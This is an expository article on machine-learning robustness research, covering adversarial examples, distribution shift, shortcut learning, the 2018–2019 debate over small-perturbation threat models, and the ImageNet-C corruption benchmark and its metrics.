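# From Adversarial Perturbations to Distribution Shift: How Robustness Research Widened into Machine Learning Reliability

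## Adversarial examples, test sets and the ways data can change

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ from those it learned from. Much of the modern research stems from the discovery in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network give a wrong answer. Researchers focused mainly on such changes for some years, but in the second half of the 2010s they turned increasingly to changes that nobody intends, such as blurred pictures, unfamiliar objects, data from a new hospital or a differently worded sentence. They also studied whether a model could flag inputs it was not equipped to handle, and whether its stated confidence could be trusted. Most of this work used image classifiers, and the basic ideas are easiest to explain with them.

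### Classifiers and their test sets

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. An image classifier takes in pixel brightness values and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck", usually with a probability. Developers collect pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the classification rules by hand.

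Two collections of labelled pictures recur throughout the literature. The smaller, CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. It has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000, picked at random, for testing. The far larger one is ImageNet, in which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. In practice, "ImageNet" usually means the 1,000-category subset used in an annual contest that began in 2010, with photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Contestants trained their models on the public images, then submitted answers for test images whose labels the organisers held back.

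The contest usually scored programs by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning figure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error at about 5%. By this measure the problem looked solved, and the organisers then retired the classification track.

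That yardstick was accuracy on a held-out test set, meaning examples that developers keep out of training and use to estimate how accurate the model will be on new data. The reasoning behind it is short. Call the source of the data $D$, and let $f(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to input $x$, whose right label is $y$. The quantity of interest is the error rate over everything $D$ could produce:

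$$L_D(f) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) \neq y]$$

Nobody can measure $L_D$ directly, so researchers estimate it with the error on a test set drawn at random from $D$. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is small. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) put the 95% confidence interval at no more than one percentage point either way. They also point out that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning assumes that future examples come from $D$ too. If they come from a different distribution, the sampling argument gives no guarantee, however large the test set.

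Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much error can rise when the assumption fails. They used pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine locations that were not in the training data. The error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. All the locations were in the same region and had a similar mix of animals, so a difference in species is unlikely to explain the gap. A developer who had tested only at the familiar locations would have expected about half the error rate that the classifier had at the new ones.

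### Changes too small to see

Held-out tests also leave out inputs that somebody has built to cause a mistake. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately designed to make a model err. The best-known kind comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

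$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

with every pixel staying inside its permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to approximate one. It found a visually near-identical, misclassified image for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures they turned assorted objects into an "ostrich" for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, with an average change of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, which made it hard to dismiss them as the quirk of one training run.

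Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the attack quick to compute. Their fast gradient sign method uses a single calculation to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that does. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints their most famous result, an image of a panda that the network labels a "gibbon" after a change too small to see. On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the method produced an error rate of 87%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

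A small-perturbation attack, then, changes a correctly handled input by no more than a fixed small amount. A classifier withstands every such attack on an image if $f(x+\delta) = y$ for every change $\delta$ whose largest effect on any one pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is at most $\varepsilon$. Across a whole source of data, the error rate becomes

$$\text{worst-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

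where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A single harmful $\delta$ is enough to count the image as lost. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this condition its standard form, with the training loss in place of the count of mistakes, and turned it into a recipe: find the most damaging change to each training image, then train on the result. As Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe in a paper otherwise critical of the field's narrow focus, the measure is still an average over images. Only the choice of change is a worst case.

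Later networks have also been vulnerable to adversarial examples, and researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Worst case and average case

Fog does not choose its pixels to suit the network. For faults of that sort Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed a different quantity. Let $C$ be a collection of common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, each weighted by how often it occurs in the world, and let $c(x)$ be the image after corruption $c$. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy on such images, and the matching error rate is

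$$\text{average-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(c(x))\neq y\}\big]$$

An average over changes has replaced the maximum. A toy example, simplified from an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, shows most clearly how much that matters.

Suppose a classifier takes greyscale pictures of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies half of the pixels by +1 and the other half by −1, adds the results, and labels the picture "cow" if the total is positive and "horse" if it is negative. One picture of a cow scores +20. If noise independently moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in size. The score stays close to 20, so the label is still "cow".

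An attacker with the same allowance of 0.01 per pixel can darken every pixel that counts positively and brighten every pixel that counts negatively, so that every change lowers the score. The score falls by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, from 20 to −80, and the answer becomes "horse". If every picture in a test set started with a score of about 20 on the correct side, the error rate would be practically 0% under the noise and 100% under attack, even though the limit on each pixel's change is the same. Coin-toss noise would have to be twenty times as strong, at 0.2 per pixel, to cause errors on about one picture in six.

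Real networks show the same gap, even though they are not simple sums. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits. Tailored changes with an average size of 0.058 made it misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1 made it misclassify none, and noise of size 0.3 made it misclassify 5%. Training on random noise does not help much against an attacker. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on noisy images, its error under the fast gradient sign attack stayed between 86% and 90%, about the same as without the noise. Training on the attacks reduced the error to 18%.

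The worst-case measure does not cover everything the average-case measure does. For example, a guarantee for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel does not apply to fog, which alters most pixels by far more than that.

### How data change on their own

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, put it in one line:

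$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{later}}(x,y)$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$ together with right label $y$. Data from the training source are in-distribution, and data from another source are out-of-distribution. The formula is very general, and it helps to ask which part of $P$ has moved.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labelling rule stays the same. For example, a classifier trained to recognise chairs and bicycles in photographs may later receive paintings of them. A painted chair is still a chair, but the network was trained only on photographs. Most image corruptions are also covariate shifts. The classical remedy is to give extra weight to training examples that are more common in the new data, but this helps little if the training set contains nothing like a painting.

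In other cases, known as label shift, the inputs for each class look the same as before, but the classes occur at different rates. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still running in January, during an outbreak. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a coughing patient has about a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia. At 5%, the chance is 32%. The symptoms are the same, but a model that learned the August odds will badly underestimate the chance of pneumonia during the outbreak. Label shift is fairly tractable, and Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the new rates from the model's own outputs, without new labels, provided that the training data include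 every class.

New classes break that condition. *WildIng* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, pairs images from the Serengeti with images from the American Southwest, which differ in both scenery and species. An ordinary classifier can only assign labels it was trained on, so one trained on African species must label a coyote as one of them. Adjusting the class probabilities or reweighting examples will not fix this, so the useful response is to detect that the input is unfamiliar.

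### Shortcuts

Distribution shift does the most damage to a model that has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. For example, most photographs of cows include grass, so a model can score well by recognising grass. In the standard illustration, Beery and colleagues gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore", and not "cow".

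The camera-trap data are stronger evidence than a few pictures. When the same researchers cropped the images tightly around the animals, removing most of the background, the error rate fell from 41% to 20% at new locations and from 19% to 8% at familiar ones. The error rate at new locations was still more than twice as high, so the background cannot explain the whole difference.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why an ordinary test does not catch the problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. All three rules do well on a held-out test set because it has the same regularities as the training set. When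 the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. Out-of-distribution tests can therefore distinguish between rules that an in-distribution test cannot tell apart.

### Older roots

Little of this was new in principle. Lipton and colleagues trace relevant work to epidemiology in 1966 and econometrics in 1977. Speech researchers had shared test recordings with background noise since 2000. In 2006, Storkey and Sugiyama's *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* described the same-source assumption as "commonly violated", and in 2009 Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues published a book on the subject, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Research on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, and on anomaly detection, the search for data points unlike the rest, also predates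 deep learning.

Computer vision had a clear early warning in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), for which Torralba and Efros trained a program to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance, although many of those collections were supposed to sample the same visual world. Programs for finding cars scored an average of 53.4% on the collection they were trained on, but 27.5% on the others. Larger collections can still be told apart. In 2025, *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* reported that modern networks could identify which of three large datasets an image came from 84.7% of the time, where chance is 33%.

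The late 2010s revived these concerns and joined them together, with deep networks as the common subject and public benchmarks as the common method. Nine cases, with the years of their main studies, trace that work:

- 2018: the argument that small perturbations were too narrow a target
- 2019: ImageNet-C, a benchmark of noise, blur, weather and compression
- 2019 to 2021: AugMix and PixMix, which train networks on altered copies of images
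- 2019: ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set
- 2019: ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong
- 2016 onwards: detection of inputs unlike the training data
- 2017 onwards: the calibration of modern neural networks
- 2018: pneumonia detectors that faltered at new hospitals
- 2019 and 2020: HANS, contrast sets and CheckList, which test language models for shortcuts

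## The 2018 argument that small perturbations were too narrow a target

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against small-perturbation attacks, and many presented them as improvements in security. In July of that year Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether these defences improved security. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped start the line of work they criticised. Goodfellow (2018) also argued in a talk that year for a definition of "adversarial example" that does not require the change to be small.

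### Five levels of freedom for the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack as a game whose rules state what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, who moves first and which inputs the attacker can supply. They distinguish five levels of freedom over the input:

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed too little for a person to notice | No compelling case found |
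| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems genuine to a person | A command to a voice assistant, hidden in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required message or function | Spam email or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

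In the boxing example, a pirate has to get the match past software that looks for copyrighted streams. The changes to the video can be obvious, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. Real pirates had already tried filming a television screen.

In the voice-assistant example, an attacker plays a voicemail or a television advertisement that makes the device unlock a security system or buy something. The sound must not alarm anyone in the room, but it need not resemble any particular recording. The paper acknowledges that this example depends on the device's design. If the device confirms commands aloud, anyone listening will notice the attack anyway, and if nobody is listening, the attacker doesn't need to disguise the sound.

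"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" searched for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an undetectable change, but found no compelling example. Subtle changes often help an attacker, who may go unnoticed for longer. But if a subtle change fails, the attacker can try a more visible one or start from a different image.

### Why the usual rules had little to do with security

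Well over fifty papers had used much the same rules for small-perturbation attacks. The usual limit on the size of a change is a poor guide to what people notice. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it counts as a large change by that measure.

The most common motivating example was a stop sign subtly altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is much easier and works every time. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody tampers with them. They found similar problems with the examples involving number plates, cheques and malware.

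They also proposed a simple check, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), a defended CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 96.3% for an undefended one. An attacker picking images at random would need about 8 tries on average to find an error in the defended network, and about 27 in the undefended one.

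Gilmer and colleagues then tested the best defence available for handwritten digits, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images. Nobody had broken it with the kind of attack it was designed to resist. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background pixels, leaving the digit readable, its accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line at a random angle across each image, which required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

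Even under the usual rules, the reported results were unreliable. Computing the worst possible change exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and report how often it succeeds. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is. Follow-up work had already shown that 18 published defences were less robust than reported.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' view that a classifier should be easier to attack if it errs on a larger part of the input space. He replied that the size of that part seldom matters, because errors that fill almost none of the space can still be easy to find and repeat. How often an attacker will be present matters more. In one published comparison, a defence was worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

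### What they recommended

Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers who claim to improve security should start from at least one real system and a plausible attacker, and should justify any loss of ordinary accuracy. These researchers should also test defences on kinds of alteration left out of training, and consider fixes outside the classifier, such as a voice assistant that notifies its owner whenever it receives a command. Researchers who preferred to study small perturbations could still do so, but should present the work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but this had not yet happened.

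Two months later Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), again including Goodfellow, proposed a contest with no limit on the size of the change in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders would submit a program that labels pictures "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. Attackers, with full access to the program, could submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously judged to be a bird or a bicycle. A single confident mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. To stop programs from declining everything, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. They planned to open the full contest only after defences could withstand three fixed attacks in a warm-up.

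### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Gilmer and colleagues had argued mainly from examples. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, January 2019) added a mathematical argument that attacks and random noise expose the same weakness.

It starts with a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Take an image $x_0$ that it labels correctly, at distance $d$ from the boundary, so that all the errors lie on the far side. Now add Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single random number, also with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier errs when it exceeds $d$. The error rate in noise is therefore

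$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The result is positive because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

Suppose the classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy images when $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy version is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far away as the nearest error. With only three numbers per image, the typical distance would be 0.17, which is less than 0.23. The gap therefore comes from the number of dimensions and doesn't require anything unusual about the classifier.

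The formula also accounts for the error rate of the toy cow picture described earlier, which lies 0.2 from its boundary.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula described them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the linear prediction. The prediction was least accurate for a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, where the nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

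One ImageNet example was a picture of a panda. At $\sigma = 0.08$, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy versions as a miniature poodle. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle" error, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so the formula can be far off for a single picture.

There is also a theorem that applies to every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. Let $q$ be the distribution of noisy versions of one image, $E$ the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and $\mu$ the probability, below one half, that a noisy version falls in $E$. Write $\epsilon^*_q(E)$ for the median distance from a noisy version to its nearest error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

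$$\epsilon^*_q(E) \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality when the boundary is flat. In words, for a given error rate in noise, no classifier can keep its errors farther from a typical noisy image than a linear one does. With 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy images must lie within 0.23 of an error.

The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit. A developer could move errors much farther from the noisy images only by enormously reducing the error rate in noise. Even with very strong noise of $\sigma = 0.6$, a distance of 5 would require an error rate below $10^{-15}$, although changes smaller than 5 are almost invisible in an ImageNet picture.

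The theorem concerns noisy images, but most attacks start from clean ones. For clean images, the evidence for the link is experimental, and Ford and colleagues themselves found an exception. The digit-recognition network from Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but means the network no longer resembles a linear classifier.

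Kindermans and Staats (2022) later tested the link in a more controlled setting in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They generated 66 million pictures of curves and trained a network to tell whether each curve crossed itself. The network classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly, and most of its mistakes were on difficult cases. Despite the vast amount of clean training data, a barely visible attack reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. Training on noisy pictures removed over 90% of the errors that the attack caused, much as Ford and colleagues would have predicted.

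### Whether the two kinds of robustness improve together

Ford and colleagues concluded that progress against attacks should come with progress on realistic corruptions. They recommended that researchers who propose defences also report results on a common-corruption benchmark such as ImageNet-C. Testing in noise could expose a bad defence with little effort. They tested several published ImageNet defences that others had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

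Their corruption results only partly support the conclusion. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Adversarial training raised average accuracy across the corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%, with large gains on noise and several kinds of blur. But it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe loss of contrast, and from 76.6% to 44.2% on the thickest fog.

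Yin and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Ford paper, set out to explain the losses. Their accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. The last column divides the adversarially trained network's error rate by the ordinary network's, so a number above 1 means adversarial training raised the error rate.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio of error rates |
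|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 0.46 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 0.53 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 1.30 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 2.55 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 2.73 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 81.0% | 1.08 |

In the bottom row, average accuracy improved, but the average ratio, known as mean corruption error, became 8% worse. The ordinary network made few mistakes on brightness and fog, so a modest number of extra mistakes there raises the ratio sharply. Which measure matters more depends on whether a user cares about the total number of mistakes or about preserving accuracy on corruptions the ordinary network already handled well.

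Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of spatial frequency. High-frequency information is fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, and low-frequency information is broad variation across the picture. Random noise contains a lot of fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mostly affect the broad variation. To see which kind a network depended on, they added waves of different frequencies to the test images, one at a time. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the broadest waves. Adversarial training and training on noise both made networks much less sensitive to fine waves but more sensitive to the broadest ones. Networks trained by either method apparently learn to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad variation that fog affects.

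They also reported a result that frequency alone cannot explain. Training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog should have helped with fog, but it lowered accuracy on the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that broad variation carries so much of a natural image's content that a network cannot easily learn to ignore it. A varied mixture of image transformations worked better than any single kind of noise, raising average accuracy to 86% and improving results on all but one of the 15 corruptions.

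*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) tested a wider range of faults on a five-class subset of ImageNet. There were ten, including rotation, partial obstruction and colour changes. The robustness score was accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. It averaged 0.85 for the ordinary network and 0.84 or 0.85 for four adversarially trained ones. Training on all ten faults did not help against attacks either. When an attacker who knew the network used the fast gradient sign method, the score was 0.02 with or without this training.

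They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, which is too strong. In one of their adversarially trained networks, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise and fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on contrast, so the average was unchanged because gains and losses cancelled. The result also depends on which corruptions are tested. Noise and blur, where adversarial training helps most, make up eight of the 15 corruptions that Yin and colleagues used, but only two of the ten here. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Ford and colleagues made: when resistance to small perturbations improves, resistance to noise and blur usually improves too, while resistance to fog and contrast often gets worse. Later tests on rebuilt ImageNet data showed that gains on artificial corruptions of any kind carry over only weakly to natural changes in photographs.

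### The case for a precise problem

In February 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Mądry and Goodfellow, replied in defence of the small-perturbation rules in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They agreed that the rules are "highly limited" and do not match real threats, but argued that because the rules are exact, researchers can compare defences and prove claims wrong. They added that a model which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers.

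They also gave reasons to study the worst case even when no criminal is involved. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. If a capable attacker cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that random situations will not either. They also saw robustness as a measure of progress towards human abilities, since small perturbations can reduce a program's accuracy from superhuman to no better than guessing.

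The argument from failure is sound where the attacker controls the pixels directly, because an attacker who can make any change can also make a small one. It is weaker where the attacker has to work through a camera or cannot see inside the model. It also does not show that solving the small problem helps solve the larger one. The digit experiment supports Gilmer and colleagues on this point, since the defence that did best against small perturbations had no resistance to a change of background. The two positions are compatible if resisting small perturbations is necessary for robustness but is little evidence of resistance to other changes.

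### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The narrow problem of robustness to small perturbations is still largely unsolved after a decade of work, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025). Such robustness is also still hard to measure. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that tests of attacks often have flaws that make them unreliable. It presents a common protocol and a public ranking for finding the attacks that best expose a model's weaknesses.

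Mądry has moved towards the critics' position. *Robust ML*, his slides for a talk at the US standards agency NIST, reports a lot of progress on small perturbations but identifies a larger obstacle, the lack of a proper specification. To guarantee that a model is robust, someone must write down in advance every change it should withstand, and nobody can do that for weather, lighting and everything else in a scene. Mądry proposes monitoring and auditing models instead of certifying them.

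Much of the field has since turned to language models, where attackers have the freedom that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to consider. A user trying to get a harmful answer can type anything and doesn't have to stay close to an original input. Rando and colleagues, who include Nicholas Carlini, the first author of the 2019 reply, argue that this has made progress harder to define, achieve and measure. People still find better attacks by hand than automated searches do, and judging whether an answer is harmful is much less clear-cut than counting wrong labels. Rando and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues in describing the old limit on pixel changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and they credit the limit with making methods comparable.

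*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recommends narrower goals for language-model research. It points to the public leaderboards that helped correct faulty evaluations of image classifiers, at a time when independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences. The authors doubt that independent researchers will do the same for large language models, which take much more time and computing power to attack.

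## ImageNet-C: a benchmark of noise, blur, weather and compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Ford and colleagues recommended, by using a program to degrade ImageNet photographs in 75 fixed ways. Earlier studies of blurred or noisy pictures had each chosen their own distortions. A fixed set let researchers compare methods directly and made it harder to test a new method only on the distortions that suited it.

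### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

| Group | Corruptions and their everyday causes |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (dim light), shot noise (light arriving in discrete units), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a fast-moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens or window, fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
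| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation (enlarging a small image), JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to extreme. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied all 75 combinations to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, labelled photographs that researchers commonly use as a test set, to produce 3.75 million corrupted images. The corruptions also include some randomness, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

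ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the first version of the paper, therefore told researchers not to train on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version they only discouraged training on them, and asked researchers to state whether they had. In both versions they allowed training on other distortions. They also supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation) so that developers could tune their methods without using the test.

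### Two scores that can disagree

Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's top-1 error, the share of pictures for which its first answer is wrong, on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, on the same pictures:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

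This is the corruption error. Its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

Researchers usually give it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it is good at recognising objects in any picture. To measure how much a network loses when the picture gets worse, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract its error on clean images first:

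$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The average of these 15 values is the relative mCE.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two corruptions, each with one severity, and that the networks have these error rates:

| | Clean | Noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
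| Old network (the baseline) | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| New network | 20% | 64% | 45% |

The new network's corruption errors are 64/80 = 80% and 45/60 = 75%, so its mCE is 77.5, a clear improvement on the old network's 100. But noise adds 44 percentage points to its error, compared with 40 for the old network, and fog adds 25 points, compared with 20. The relative corruption errors are therefore 110% and 125%, and the relative mCE is 117.5. The new network makes fewer mistakes on clean, noisy and foggy pictures, but its accuracy falls more when noise or fog is added.

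### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Real networks showed a milder version of the same pattern. All of those below were trained only on clean ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
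| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE by almost a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the later networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate overall, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

AlexNet classified 56.5% of clean images correctly and, averaged over the 15 corruptions, about 21% of corrupted ones. ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of clean images and 39.2% of corrupted ones correctly. Its lead over AlexNet was about 20 points on clean images and 18 on corrupted ones, so its advantage did not grow when the images were corrupted.

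This conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the percentage points of accuracy lost. Measured by the share of clean accuracy kept, ResNet-50 was clearly more robust, at 52% to AlexNet's 37%. AlexNet also had less accuracy to lose. It was wrong on 92.3% of the pictures with impulse noise and could hardly do worse. The average also hides differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's relative error was 62% of AlexNet's for brightness and 79% for fog, but 132% for JPEG compression and 146% for elastic stretching.

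The conclusion also applies only up to ResNet. DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine internal features more extensively, did better on both scores, and their larger versions did better still. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE, so the benchmark can reveal differences that clean accuracy does not. Clean accuracy is still a good guide to performance on ImageNet-C. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 architectures under matched training settings. ResNeXt-101 came first on both clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C, and three networks were in the top five on both.

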